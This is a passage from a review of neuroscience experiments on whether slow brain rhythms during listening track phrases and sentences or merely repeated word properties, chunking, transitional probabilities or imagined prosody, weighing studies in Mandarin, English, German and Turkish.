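The 2016 study also reported that MEG activity fell sharply near the ends of phrases and sentences. This test used 90 longer Chinese sentences, each with a noun phrase of three or four syllables followed by a verb phrase of four or five. As a rough counterpart to overall activity, Frank and Yang measured the length of the vector at each syllable (the square root of the sum of its squared values). It dropped sharply just after the same boundaries.

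The drop results from how the scheme treats unfinished words. A string of syllables that crosses a phrase boundary rarely forms the start of a word, so the first syllable of a phrase usually starts a new set of candidate words. The vectors of these many different words partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a short vector. Frank and Yang did not design the scheme for this purpose, which makes the match more impressive. But this explanation also means that the drop marks the beginning of a word, which a listener could notice without building a phrase.

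Recordings from the surface of the brain had suggested that phrases and sentences engage partly different tissue. Across the electrodes that responded at the phrase or sentence rate but not at the word rate, power at the phrase rate was negatively correlated with power at the sentence rate. Frank and Yang found a negative correlation between the same two peaks (r = −0.43) in the 10.0% of vector dimensions that met a similar criterion. This may happen because different word properties recur at different rates, as with the noun and verb dimensions in the worked example.

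Selection alone can be expected to produce part of such a negative correlation. If dimensions are selected for having a large peak at either 1 Hz or 2 Hz, those selected for one peak will often have an ordinary value at the other, even if the two are unrelated overall. The same is true of electrodes selected this way, so even without the simulation, the negative correlation is weak evidence that phrases and sentences are processed separately.

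### The word-salad test

The position formula also gives a prediction for the word salad that Frank and Yang proposed, in which only the nouns are replaced. Suppose that half of the replacement words are adjectives and half are verbs. The verb dimension then has the averages 0, ½, 1, ½, so that

1 Hz: (0 − 1)² + (½ − ½)² = 1

2 Hz: (0 − ½ + 1 − ½)² = 0

The 2 Hz value is zero, but the 1 Hz value is the same as for real sentences, where the two noun positions already cancelled each other out at that rate. In this idealised case, the lexical account predicts a peak at the sentence rate and none at the phrase rate, even though the stream contains neither sentences nor phrases.

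In another version of the simulation, Frank and Yang kept the adjectives and verbs in place and filled the other positions with words drawn at random from all the English sentences. The simulation again predicted power at 1 Hz.

A 1 Hz peak in people listening to word salad would be hard for the structural account to explain. A missing peak would count against the lexical account, but not decisively, because a defender could attribute it to a change in how people listen, as Frank and Yang did for the missing 1 Hz peak with shuffled syllables. That explanation would be less convincing for word salad, which consists of whole words. A task that required listeners to attend to each word's meaning would help to rule it out.

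English also makes the materials hard to construct, because many one-syllable words belong to more than one grammatical category and a random replacement can create a phrase by accident. In "dry sensed rubs fat", "rubs fat" is a verb phrase. Such phrases would matter only if they occurred at regular positions.

Similar experiments give the lexical account some support at the phrase rate. Zhao and colleagues found a phrase-rate response to Mandarin streams that had a regular pattern of word categories but no grammatical phrases, though they also found one to phrases without such a pattern.

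### Is the simpler account more likely to be true?

If both accounts predict the same peaks, simplicity might decide between them, and Frank and Yang argue that it favours their lexical account. To build the phrase "dry fur", a listener must already know that "dry" can be an adjective and "fur" a noun, so every structural account includes properties of single words. The lexical account uses those properties without phrase-building, and its word vectors do not depend on the sentence in which the words appear.

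The argument shows that the peaks alone do not prove phrase building, but it is weaker evidence that the brain responses come from single words. Frank and Yang acknowledge that their simulation does not rule out that the brain tracks hierarchical structure, or even that the 2016 recordings reflect it. They also mention Martin and Doumas's phrase-building model, which *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension* (2022) presents alongside Frank and Yang's as a competing explanation of the same peaks.

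Unlike the structural account, the lexical account also has to assume that the summed activity of very many neurons differs between nouns and verbs. On both accounts, listeners must have information about word categories, but that information need not produce a rhythm that sensors outside the head can detect. The simulation makes such a rhythm easier to detect than it may be in the brain, because it computes power separately in each dimension before averaging. Two dimensions with opposite patterns both add to the peak, whereas opposite responses from neighbouring groups of neurons could cancel before they reached a sensor.

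The assumption has some support. Frank and Yang cite studies in which word vectors helped decode the brain activity of people reading single words or stories. They claim only that the vectors recur with the same rhythm as neural activity, not that they literally describe it.

Another objection is that the match for English is partly a result of tuning. The simulation has three adjustable settings: the mean delay, the spread of the delays and the amount of noise. Frank and Yang tried 125 combinations on the English sentences, then ran a finer search, and chose the final values by looking at which spectra resembled the human one. They gave no numerical measure of how closely the curves agreed.

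This objection barely weakens the main result. The slow peaks were clearly visible for most combinations because, under the formulas, delay and noise change how far a peak rises above its surroundings but do not create differences between word positions. Frank and Yang also tuned the settings on a separate set of vectors and kept them for Chinese, so the four Chinese conditions are the fairer test. The simulation reproduced the main differences between those conditions.

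Explaining the peaks by single words is simpler, but how much that matters depends on what else the brain must do. The list of word vectors for "fat rat sensed fear" does not specify who sensed what, so a listener must combine the words somehow to understand the sentence. If the brain does this by building phrases, leaving phrases out of the explanation shortens it without reducing what the brain has to do. If people usually understand sentences without building a full hierarchy, the single-word explanation does describe a simpler process. Frank and Yang mention how often people build a full hierarchy as an open debate, and cite *How hierarchical is language use?*, a 2012 article by Frank, Rens Bod and Morten Christiansen, for the view that non-hierarchical processing is common.

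Frank and Christiansen returned to the subject in 2018 with *Hierarchical and sequential processing of language*, a response challenging the review in which Ding and colleagues argued for rules over word-level statistics. It frames the dispute in terms of hierarchical and sequential processing, a broader contrast than that between grammatical rules and N-grams, because an N-gram model is only one way to process words in sequence.

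The objections to N-grams do not apply to the word-vector simulation, but the artificial language from the 2016 study is a problem for it. Listeners showed a sentence-rate peak only after training, whereas the simulation uses Skipgram vectors, which are derived from hundreds of millions of words and stay fixed. The published simulation therefore cannot reproduce the change, and the lexical account has to explain the change by the position labels that the listeners had just learned.

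## Accounts based on chunking, relatedness, word transitions and prosody

In the 2016 artificial-language experiment, a sentence-rate peak appeared only after training had changed how listeners grouped the syllables. Several accounts that fall between the structural and lexical ones build on such findings. They attribute the slow peaks to something other than fixed word properties, but they don't require grammatical phrases.

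### Chunking by a taught rule

*How Low-Frequency Neural Activity Structures Language in Time* describes chunking as dividing words into groups regardless of their internal structure. A 1 Hz peak should therefore appear whenever listeners form one group per second.

Jin and colleagues tested this with MEG by teaching 16 listeners two opposite rules for grouping Mandarin nouns. Half the nouns named living things, such as "monkey" and "tulip", and the other half nonliving things, such as "teacup" and "hotel". Each noun lasted half a second, so words came at 2 Hz and pairs at 1 Hz. In one block, a valid pair had two nouns of the same kind, and in the other it had one of each kind. Listeners had to divide each 12-second sequence into pairs and report whether any pair broke the rule, and they answered correctly about 85% of the time.

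The most informative sequences alternated between the two valid pairs (L is a living thing, N a nonliving one):

```
Same-kind rule:       [N N] [L L] [N N] [L L] ...
Different-kind rule:  [N L] [L N] [N L] [L N] ...
```

Without the brackets, the lower sequence is the upper one with its first word removed. The listener hears the same pattern of words, shifted by half a second, but groups it differently. This is where the accounts part:

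- **Lexical account.** Neurons that respond to living things would be active for two words and quiet for two, which is a cycle of two seconds. The peak should be at 0.5 Hz. At the pair rate, the position formula gives (0 − 0 + 1 − 1)² = 0.
- **Relatedness account.** Related words get a smaller response, so large and small responses alternate and produce a 1 Hz peak. Under the same-kind rule, the large response falls on the first word of each pair. Under the different-kind rule, it falls on the second. Half a second is half of a 1 Hz cycle, so the phase should differ by 180° between the rules.
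- **Chunking account.** The response keeps time with the start of each pair under both rules. The peak should be at 1 Hz, with a phase difference of 0°.

| | Peak | Phase difference at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical account | 0.5 Hz, none at 1 Hz | No consistent value |
| Relatedness account | 1 Hz | 180° |
| Chunking account | 1 Hz | 0° |
| Listeners | 1 Hz, none at 0.5 Hz | 0.5° (99% interval −22.9° to 18.7°) |

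The phase difference was significantly closer to 0° than to 180° in 258 of the 306 MEG sensors. Jin and colleagues also mixed in sequences with the two valid pairs in random order. The mean phase difference for these was 20.3° (99% interval −0.1° to 56.6°), which is less exact but still far from 180°.

The random sequences were included to prevent a shortcut. If all the sequences had alternated, a listener could have ignored the first word under the different-kind rule and applied the same-kind rule to the rest. The phase result is also evidence that listeners did not do this, because their groups would have started one word late and the phase difference would have been 180°.

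A response that depended only on the words and their relations would have shifted with the words. The measured response stayed with the pairs, which is strong evidence against relatedness as the source of this peak but weaker evidence against the lexical account in general. Every word in the experiment was a noun, so the test left out parts of speech, which the lexical explanation of "dry fur rubs skin" mainly relies on. The brain may also distinguish living from nonliving things too weakly to produce a visible 0.5 Hz peak in MEG.

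The result does not show syntax either, because "monkey tulip" is not a Mandarin phrase and the listeners had learned the pairing rules just before the recording. If a rule like this can produce a peak, a peak at the phrase rate of real sentences shows at most that listeners group the words. Jin and colleagues leave open whether deliberate grouping and ordinary comprehension use the same mechanism. They found no clear difference between the left and right frontal lobes, whereas earlier studies had found that the left responded more strongly to sentences.

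Besides grouping, decisions about the word pairs could contribute to the 1 Hz response. The task required one decision per pair, and listeners could judge a pair only on hearing its second word, so they made decisions once a second. Jin and colleagues think decisions are unlikely to be the main source, because the usual decision signals have a different distribution over the head, but they do not rule this out.

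Expectation is another possible explanation. In the random-order sequences, the first word in a pair is equally likely to be of either kind, so its kind has a surprisal of 1 bit. The rule then determines the kind of the second word, which has a surprisal of 0 bits. Surprisal therefore alternates at the same rate and with the same timing relative to the pairs under both rules, so expectation also predicts a phase difference of 0°. But a listener can form these expectations only by tracking where the pairs begin, so this explanation still requires grouping.

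### Word lists and sentences without a grouping task

Jin's listeners grouped words because the experimenters told them to. Two later studies from overlapping teams asked what happens when listeners attend to single words instead. The EEG study, by Lu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Delta-band neural activity primarily tracks sentences instead of semantic properties of words*, took aim at Frank and Yang's explanation. (Delta-band activity is brain activity below about 4 Hz.)

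Thirty-two Mandarin speakers heard word lists and sentences. The lists alternated nouns for living and nonliving things, so each category recurred once a second. Each sentence also lasted one second and consisted of a two-syllable noun and a two-syllable verb. In both cases, the listeners only had to notice occasional abstract nouns, such as "honor", which did not require combining words.

A word-vector simulation modelled on Frank and Yang's predicted a stronger 1 Hz response to the lists than to the sentences. Each list drew its living nouns from a single narrow class, such as animals, and its nonliving nouns from another, so the vectors differed sharply and consistently from one position to the next. But the listeners' 1 Hz response was significantly stronger to the sentences (p = 0.001). In a final block, the experimenters told listeners that each living noun and its nonliving neighbour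 formed a chunk and asked them to detect invalid chunks. The 1 Hz response to the lists then rose to about the level of the response to the sentences.

Some results fit the lexical account. As the simulation predicted, the lists produced a small but significant 1 Hz peak even when listeners were only monitoring for abstract nouns, and the 2 Hz response was stronger for lists than for sentences. Word properties may well contribute to these responses, although word frequency also predicted a 1 Hz peak for the lists.

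The main comparison went against the simulation, but a lexical account could still explain the result. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, only the sentences alternated between nouns and verbs. The simulation gave all 300 vector dimensions the same weight, whereas the brain may distinguish nouns from verbs more strongly than animals from tools. The effect of the chunking task is also ambiguous, because living nouns recurred at the same rate as the chunks. Closer attention to the difference between living and nonliving things could therefore have strengthened a purely lexical response. Jin's design avoids this problem by putting the lexical rhythm at 0.5 Hz and the chunks at 1 Hz.

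Predictability remains another possible explanation. Each sentence occurred between five and six times on average, so listeners could learn to expect the verbs, whereas word pairs in the lists seldom recurred. The probability of word pairs and the relatedness of neighbouring words both predicted a 1 Hz peak for the sentences and none for the lists.

Relatedness was the subject of the MEG study, by Lu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Delta-band neural tracking primarily reflects rule-based chunking instead of semantic relatedness*. The smaller response to related words is well established for the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. The simulation therefore set the response to word *k* at

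1 − r(vₖ, vₖ₋₁)

where r is the correlation between the vector of the word and the vector of the word before it. For sequences of two nonliving nouns followed by two living ones, this predicted a 1 Hz response about as strong as for noun–verb sentences. Sixteen Mandarin speakers heard both, as well as nouns in random order, and they heard the paired nouns under three different tasks.

| Sequence | Task | 1 Hz response |
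|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Detect abstract nouns | Peak |
| Paired nouns | Detect abstract nouns | Peak, weaker than for sentences |
| Random nouns | Detect abstract nouns | No peak |
| Paired nouns | Detect pairs of mixed kind | Peak, stronger than when detecting abstract nouns |
| Paired nouns | Detect changes of voice | No peak |

The last two rows are the most useful because the words and their relatedness stay the same and only the task changes. Listeners found the pairing task harder (80% correct, against 91% for detecting abstract nouns), so they may have paid closer attention during it. But the 2 Hz response to single words did not differ significantly between the tasks, so a general increase in attention is a poor explanation.

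The gap between sentences and paired nouns is less conclusive. Word frequency predicted a 1 Hz response to the sentences but not to the pairs, and again only the sentences contained verbs. The categories were also broad. A plant and an animal are not closely related, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this weakened the N400 effect. However, a flaw in the procedure may have made the gap look smaller than it was. The listeners learned about all three tasks before the recording began, so some may have grouped the nouns even when they did not have to.

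In both studies, sentences produced a clear 1 Hz peak even though the task was about single words. If that peak reflects grouping, listeners group words into sentences more or less automatically, as the structural account predicts. The chunking account is also compatible with this if grammar is treated as one well-practised way of forming groups.

### Transitional probability

Without an instructor, listeners can still find the groups, for example by using transitional probability. The best evidence concerns syllables within words. *Neural tracking of auditory statistical regularities in adults with and without dyslexia* describes a classic experiment in which 8-month-old infants heard four made-up three-syllable words in random order without pauses, and quickly learned where the words began and ended.

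Even sleeping newborns respond to such patterns. In *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) played them a language made of four pseudowords, and after two minutes a response at the word rate emerged. The newborns had no task and did not already know the pseudowords. They also seem to have remembered little of them, since in a later test their brain responses depended on whether a group of three syllables started with the right syllable, but not on the syllables after it. A peak at the rate of a unit therefore does not necessarily mean that the brain has stored the whole unit.

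Adults' brain responses can also follow the word rate in a language they don't know. In one MEG experiment, Dutch speakers listened to two-syllable Mandarin words at four syllables per second. About ten different words could follow any given word, so the transitional probability fell to 1/10 at each word boundary. The listeners' responses had peaks at 4 Hz, the syllable rate, and 2 Hz, the word rate, while shuffled syllables produced only the 4 Hz peak. *Dynamics of Functional Networks for Syllable and Word-Level Processing* found a stronger 2 Hz response to Turkish words than to a control without Turkish word patterns, in listeners who didn't know Turkish. It attributes the difference to cues in the transitions between syllables.

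These findings seem to conflict with the 2016 study, in which people who knew no Chinese showed only a syllable-rate peak. Repetition probably explains the difference. When the set of words is small, listeners hear each pair of syllables often enough to learn it, but a varied set of sentences gives them less opportunity. The findings also expose a weakness in a common control, which compares words with shuffled syllables. Shuffling changes the transitional probabilities as well as the words, so *Linguistic structure and language familiarity sharpen phoneme encoding in the brain* does not attribute differences between the two conditions to word structure alone.

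Sound can also mark boundaries, because some syllables are louder or sharper than others. *Neural tracking of prosodic and statistical rhythms jointly supports artificial language learning* (Titone, Maess and Meyer, 2026) varied prosody and transitional probability independently. Thirty-two adults heard streams of syllables at 3.33 Hz in which groups of three recurred at 1.11 Hz. A rise in pitch marked each group in half the streams. Transitional probability was 1 within groups and 0.33 between them in half the streams, and 0.25 throughout in the other half.

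| | Pitch marks the groups | Flat pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability drops between groups | Peak at 1.11 Hz | Peak at 1.11 Hz |
| Equal probabilities | Peak at 1.11 Hz | No peak |

Either cue was enough by itself to produce a peak at 1.11 Hz. The peaks produced by pitch are less informative, because the sound then has its own rhythm at that rate, which the brain could follow. With flat pitch, the sound had no clear rhythm at 1.11 Hz, so the peak must have come from the probabilities. The response to the probabilities grew during the first half of the exposure and then levelled off, as expected from learning.

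After each stream, listeners heard two groups of three syllables and chose the more familiar one. Overall, they did better than chance only when the stream had contained both cues. The probabilities alone thus produced a peak without reliable recognition, which fits the newborn result. Titone and colleagues also traced prosody to left frontal and temporal areas, and the probabilities to left temporal areas. The location of the probability effect is uncertain, since the lowest p-value among the 360 regions was 0.04 before correction for multiple comparisons.

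A syllable inside a made-up word is certain to follow the one before it, but "fur" is unlikely to follow "dry" even though the two words belong to the same phrase. In sentences made of such rare combinations, transition probability therefore drops only slightly at a phrase boundary. Repetition can make the drop larger. After experimenters trained Dutch speakers on fixed pairs of Dutch nouns that do not form phrases in Dutch, the speakers' brain responses had a peak at the rate of the pairs. So learned word transitions can produce a peak even when the grammar of the listener's own language does not group the words, but this required training on the same pairs used in the test.

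Transitional probability is also not necessary for a slow peak, as the 2016 experiment with an artificial language showed. Jin's experiment supports this, because its nouns were drawn at random from large sets, so no particular noun predicted the next.

### Prosody that listeners supply themselves

Prosody is the melody, stress and rhythm of speech, including the breaks that divide it into groups of words. Frequency-tagging experiments remove prosody from the sound, but listeners may silently imagine it, much as readers hear an inner voice. Some evidence comes from the closure positive shift, a slow brain response at the boundaries of spoken groups. This response also appears when no pause or change of pitch marks the boundary, and when people reading silently reach a comma.

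Glushko, Poeppel and Steinhauer (2022), in *Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses*, argue that the materials of the 2016 study, which Poeppel co-wrote, could not separate silent prosody from syntax. In "new plans give hope", the natural place for a break is also the main phrase boundary. In the Chinese sentences with a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable noun, a break in the middle would have split a word or a tight compound, so listeners would have avoided it regardless of phrase structure. Silent prosody therefore predicts the same result as syntax, which is a phrase-rate peak for sentences like "new plans give hope" and none for the Chinese sentences.

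German allowed a better test. *Lars mag das Bild* ("Lars likes the picture") divides syntactically into one word plus three, but a speaker can comfortably pause in the middle. *Der Tisch steht da* ("the table stands there") divides into two plus two on both counts. Glushko and colleagues synthesised 40 sentences of each type from words of 320 milliseconds, which put the sentence rate at 0.78 Hz and the half-sentence rate at 1.56 Hz. Twenty-six native speakers listened for implausible sentences while EEG recorded their responses under three conditions:

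1. **Neutral speech.** All words had the same pitch and loudness, as in the 2016 study.
2. **Heard prosody.** Pitch and loudness rose on the second and fourth words.
3. **Imagined prosody.** The speech was neutral again, but listeners had to imagine the contour that they had just heard in the preceding trial.

With neutral speech, both sentence types produced a peak at the half-sentence rate. The peak was larger for the sentences of one plus three words, which have no syntactic phrase recurring at that rate. The two peaks also seem to have different origins. Their sizes were not significantly correlated across listeners (p = 0.87), whereas the sentence-rate peaks for the two types were (p = 0.01). The half-sentence peak for the two-plus-two sentences was also stronger towards the back of the head.

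The contour then affected the two types in opposite ways. The table shows how half-sentence power changed compared with neutral speech, in multiples of the background power at nearby frequencies.

| Sentence type | Heard prosody | Imagined prosody |
|---|---|---|
| Two plus two | +1.88 | +0.54 |
| One plus three | No significant change | −0.78 |

In the one-plus-three sentences, the contour also lowered the sentence-rate peak, by 0.92 when heard and 0.85 when imagined. The results for imagined prosody matter most, because the sound was the same as in the neutral condition and only the instructions differed. The increase of 0.54 only just reached significance (p = 0.049), but listeners who were more affected by the heard contour also tended to be more affected by the imagined one.

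If prosody alone produced the peaks, a contour with two beats per sentence should have raised the half-sentence peak for both types. Glushko and colleagues attribute the drop to the artificial contour interfering with a break that listeners already supplied themselves in the one-plus-three sentences, probably by imagining a pause or a lengthened word. They had predicted a difference of this kind, but they did not measure what listeners imagined in the neutral condition, so this explanation remains a conjecture. They conclude that neither a purely syntactic nor a purely prosodic account fits the data.

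The lexical account, like the prosodic one, predicts the unexpected half-sentence peak. Most of the one-plus-three sentences had the order name, verb, article or preposition, noun. A word-vector dimension that is high only for articles has the averages 0, 0, 1, 0, and the position formulas give it as much power at the half-sentence rate as at the sentence rate. The lexical account has more trouble explaining why the imagined contour changed the response to exactly the same words.

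Supporters of the structural account can reply that silent prosody may depend on syntax. A listener usually has to work out which words belong together before placing a sensible break, and Glushko and colleagues agree that silent prosody often reflects the listener's first analysis of the sentence. Even the break in *Lars mag | das Bild* comes just before a noun phrase. If silent prosody does depend on syntax, a prosodic peak would still be indirect evidence that the listener had found the phrases.

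The reply works better for some sentences than for others. *Das Bild* is a phrase, but *Lars mag* is not, so a listener who hears two equal halves has grouped the words by balance rather than by syntax. A listener can also follow an instruction to imagine a contour without using the phrase structure, and the instruction changed the peaks while the syntax stayed the same. At least part of the response therefore depends on how listeners time and stress the words, even if syntax often guides that timing and stress.

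## Do the peaks follow phrases or repeated word categories?

Phrases and word categories recur at the same rates in "dry fur rubs skin", but four later experiments separated them. Burroughs and colleagues used English. Zhao and colleagues used Mandarin, as did Chia-Wen Lo and colleagues in *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension*. Most recently, Tezcan, Coopmans and Martin (2026) used Turkish in *Neural Tracking of Language Emerges from Distributed Synchronization, Sensitivity to Syntax*.

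The table shows whether each account predicts a peak at the phrase rate, and what the listeners' phase coherence showed.

| Experiment | Stream | Structural account | Lexical account | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs | Adjective–noun ("cold food") | Peak | Peak | Peak |
| | Adjective–verb ("rough give") | None | Peak | Not significant (p = 0.063) |
| | Mixed phrases ("that word", "send less") | Peak | Smaller peak | Weak peak (p = 0.042) |
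| | Random words | None | None | None |
| Lo | Sentences ("white sheep eat grass") | Peak | Peak | Peak |
| | Reversed pairs ("sheep white grass eat") | None | Peak | None |
| Zhao | Verb–adverb phrases in fixed order | Peak | Peak | Peak |
| | Verb–adverb phrases in random order | Peak | None | Weak peak (p = 0.044) |
| | Noun plus random word | None | Peak | Weak peak (p = 0.043) |
| | Random words | None | None | None |
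| Tezcan | Sentences, sensible or nonsensical | Peak | Peak | Peak |
| | The same sentences in reverse | None | Peak | Smaller peak |
| | Words in random order | None | None | None |

### Adjectives followed by nouns or verbs

Burroughs and colleagues recorded EEG from 20 English speakers listening to one-syllable words at about three per second. They left out words that can belong to more than one category, such as "drink".

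They also checked that the adjective–verb stream was regular enough to test the lexical account. They summed each stream's word vectors with alternating signs, which is close to the phrase-rate formula for two positions. With the score for shuffled words set to 1, the scores were 1.87 for the adjective–noun stream, 2.41 for the adjective–verb stream, 1.41 for the mixed phrases and 1.13 for the random words. On the lexical account, the adjective–verb stream should therefore produce at least as large a peak as the adjective–noun stream.

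The adjective–noun stream produced a clear peak (p < 0.005), but the adjective–verb peak missed significance (p = 0.063). This is poor evidence that there was no response. The random-word condition has data from only 16 of the 20 listeners, and when Burroughs and colleagues repeated the analysis on those 16, the adjective–verb peak was significant (p = 0.044) and the mixed-phrase peak was not (p = 0.15). Which of these two peaks is significant therefore depends on whether the other four listeners are included.

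A rough calculation shows how little such borderline results can support. Under fairly general assumptions, a p-value below about 0.37 favours a real effect by a likelihood ratio of at most

1 / (−e · p · ln p)

where e is about 2.718. This gives 2.1 for p = 0.063 and 2.7 for p = 0.044. Both are weak evidence for a peak, and the difference between them hardly matters.

The direct comparison is more informative. The adjective–noun response was larger than the adjective–verb response (p = 0.006, one-sided), and the same bound gives a ratio of 12 for this p-value. Burroughs and colleagues did not correct it for multiple comparisons, but multiplying it by three, for the three pairings of the streams that all 20 listeners heard, gives only 0.018. Attention is an unlikely explanation, because they reported no difference between these two streams in the response to single words. The larger adjective–noun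 response is therefore good evidence against a purely lexical account, which predicted either no difference or one in the opposite direction.

The paper gives two incompatible results for the comparison between adjective–noun phrases and mixed phrases. It first reports that the adjective–noun response was larger (p = 0.006), and then that the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.82). The second test was two-sided, but that would only roughly double the first p-value. The 0.82 almost certainly belongs to the comparison between adjective–verb pairs and mixed phrases, because that comparison is otherwise missing and the discussion treats the adjective–noun difference as significant. The 2020 preprint by Burroughs and colleagues contains the same error.

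If so, the mixed phrases, which don't repeat word categories, produced about the same response as the adjective–verb pairs, which repeat categories but don't form phrases. Neither account predicts this on its own, because a purely structural account predicts a larger response to the mixed phrases and a purely lexical account predicts a larger response to the adjective–verb pairs.

The mixed phrases are also a less clean test than they appear. Three of the six phrase types have a noun second, while determiners such as "that" and prepositions such as "from" come first. Average word properties therefore still differ between the two positions. The word-vector simulation produced a pronounced phrase-rate peak for this stream, though a smaller one than for the other two. That peak undercuts Zhao and colleagues' argument that the listeners' mixed-phrase peak rules out a purely sequential explanation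 because the stream had no sequential regularity at that rate.

Burroughs and colleagues suggest two reasons why mixed phrases produced a smaller response than adjective–noun phrases. The response may depend on the kind of phrase. For example, the head, the word that determines a phrase's type, comes second in "that word" and first in "send less". Mixed phrases may also be harder to follow. To investigate this, they played similar streams to 88 other people and asked each person whether the last stream consisted of two-word phrases or random words. The share who answered "phrases" was 97% for adjective–noun streams, 89% for mixed phrases and 79% for random words. Only the difference between adjective–noun streams and random words was significant (p = 0.031). Most people reported phrases even where the grammar allowed none, so listeners may hear groups in a stream that has no grammatical phrases.

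Two-word phrases also test only one level of grouping. Burroughs and colleagues mention an older proposal that some networks of neurons respond to particular sequences of categories, such as an adjective followed by a noun. These networks would respond to "cold food" but not to "rough give", without building any larger structure. An experiment needs phrases inside sentences to test for hierarchy.

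### Reversing the words in each pair

Lo and colleagues used four-word sentences and swapped the words within each half, as in "sheep white grass eat" for "white sheep eat grass". This breaks the phrases but leaves the lexical account's prediction exactly the same. In the position formulas, the swap turns the averages p₀, p₁, p₂, p₃ into p₁, p₀, p₃, p₂, which gives

1 Hz: (p₁ − p₃)² + (p₀ − p₂)²

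2 Hz: (p₁ − p₀ + p₃ − p₂)² = (p₀ − p₁ + p₂ − p₃)²

These are the values for the original sentences. The swap moves the peaks' timing but not their power.

Lo and colleagues' simulations were consistent with this, producing peaks at 1 and 2 Hz for the reversed pairs. The peaks appeared with all three sets of word vectors they used: Frank and Yang's, a set trained on Wikipedia, and a set from BERT, a language model that gives the same word different vectors in different contexts.

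The 31 Mandarin speakers in the EEG experiment showed neither peak. Their 1 Hz response was stronger to sentences than to any other stream (all p < 0.01), and their 2 Hz response was much weaker to reversed pairs than to either sentences or two-word phrases (both p < 0.0001). These differences are evidence against the lexical account, which predicts equal responses. Missing peaks alone would be weaker evidence, because they might result from noise.

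In another condition that supports the same conclusion, Lo and colleagues replaced each word of a sentence with one from the same position in another sentence, producing sequences such as "soldier child run grass". This also preserves the position averages, so the formulas again predict the full peaks. But the listeners had no 1 Hz peak, and their 2 Hz response did not differ significantly from their response to reversed pairs (p = 0.51).

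Zhao and colleagues object that reversing some of the Chinese sentences changed the word categories themselves. They compare some of the nouns to "teach-er", which is no longer a noun when reversed to "er-teach". They also point to sentences such as "red bird fly₁ fly₂", in which two verb syllables form one compound verb, so no category recurs at 2 Hz in the first place.

The second point is weaker than the first. The lexical account can predict a 2 Hz peak even if no category recurs every two words. In "red bird fly₁ fly₂", a property that only adjectives have takes the values 1, 0, 0, 0, which gives a power of 1 at both 1 and 2 Hz. Reversal changes the values to 0, 1, 0, 0 but leaves the power the same. But if a syllable loses its category when it moves, as with "er-teach", the averages change and the prediction no longer follows.

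Reversing syllables can also make the words harder to recognise. One stimulus begins with *mián yáng* (literally "cotton sheep"), a Mandarin word for "sheep", so reversing these syllables breaks up a word as well as a phrase. By itself, *yáng* could also mean "sun" or "ocean", among other things, and nothing nearby in a reversed pair helps the listener choose. The simulations gave every syllable the vector of the intended word. If listeners often failed to identify that word, the lexical account would predict smaller peaks than the simulations did.

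The task may have added to the difference. Listeners judged whether each ten-second trial contained plausible sentences or phrases, so they could reject a reversed stream after a second or two and stop trying to understand it. The response to single syllables did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.08 for evoked power and 0.12 for phase coherence). Listeners therefore probably kept hearing the sounds equally well, but they may have stopped recognizing the words. The English experiment is less open to these objections, since its words were chosen to have an unambiguous category in isolation.

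### Varying phrases and categories together

Zhao and colleagues varied both factors in one group of 20 Mandarin speakers. Words came at 2 Hz and pairs at 1 Hz. After each stream, listeners said whether it had been easy to understand. They were not asked to detect phrases or syllables because, in pilot runs, such tasks had led people to group the syllables in twos or fours even when there were no phrases.

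The two most informative streams are those for which the accounts predict different results. Verb–adverb phrases in random order, such as "again do" followed by "state clearly", contain phrases, but neither word category has a fixed position. Pairs of a noun and a random word, such as "electricity fake", contain a noun every second but no phrases. Both streams produced a phrase-rate peak in phase coherence (p = 0.044 and p = 0.043, respectively).

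If these peaks are real, they contradict both pure accounts, but the evidence for each favors a real effect over no effect by a ratio of at most 2.7. In evoked power, the random-order phrases again produced a marginal peak (p = 0.047), while the noun pairs produced none (p = 0.46). Zhao and colleagues point out that phase coherence is more sensitive to responses that keep time with a stimulus. That could explain why the noun pairs produced a peak only in phase coherence, but so could a false positive.

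A comparison of four streams gives a better estimate of each factor. The differences in phase coherence were:

- **Adding phrases** raised it by 0.046 when categories repeated (p = 0.008) and by 0.036 when they did not (p = 0.017).
- **Adding repeated categories** raised it by 0.042 when there were phrases (p = 0.012) and by 0.032 when there were none (p = 0.140).

Overall, both phrases (p = 0.002) and repeated categories (p = 0.017) had a significant effect, with no significant interaction (p = 0.572). Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated categories matter only when there are phrases, because the last difference in the list was not significant by itself. The results don't support this, because the two effects of repetition, 0.042 and 0.032, are nearly the same size and did not differ significantly. However, with only 20 listeners, the experiment could have missed a moderate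 interaction.

The evidence for an effect of phrases is stronger than the evidence for an effect of repeated categories. The latter comes partly from comparing verb–adverb phrases in fixed and random order, but random order also makes the position of the head unpredictable. A structural account could therefore explain the smaller response to random order by saying that such phrases are harder to build. Comparing noun pairs with random words avoids this problem, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.140).

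But the noun pairs were less regular than the verb–adverb phrases because they repeated only one category instead of two. If each category has its own dimension, alternating verbs and adverbs have a phrase-rate power of 1 + 1 = 2. If the random words in the noun pairs came equally from three other categories, the power would be 1 + 3 × (1/3)² ≈ 1.33. The lexical account therefore predicts part of the 0.046 that adding phrases seemed to contribute. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that noun–adverb pairs would have been a better control.

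The remaining comparison, between random-order phrases and random words, comes closest to isolating structure. Even here, some word regularity may be left. Mandarin restricts which meanings an adverb can have after a verb more than before it, and the examples include "again" before a verb and "downwards" after one. Let *a* be the average of some word property for adverbs that come first, *b* the average for those that come second, and *v* the average for verbs in either place. The two positions then average (a + v)/2 and (v + b)/2, which gives

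phrase-rate power ∝ (a − b)² / 4

This value is zero only if the two kinds of adverb are alike. It is probably small, because the corresponding value for phrases in fixed order is (v − b)², and verbs should differ from adverbs more than adverbs differ from one another. But the observed peak was also small, and only a simulation with the actual words could show whether this regularity is large enough to explain the peak.

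Zhao and colleagues also tested whether transitional probability could explain the size of the responses. They estimated the probabilities from Chinese Wikipedia and used them to predict phase coherence in the three streams with phrases, which included verb–noun phrases such as "feed fish". They found no relation (p = 0.923). The test was weak because it used only the average probability for each stream, which gave the predictor just three different values. They also left out the noun pairs, which were too rare in the corpus, so the regression cannot show whether transitional probability explains the difference between streams with and without phrases.

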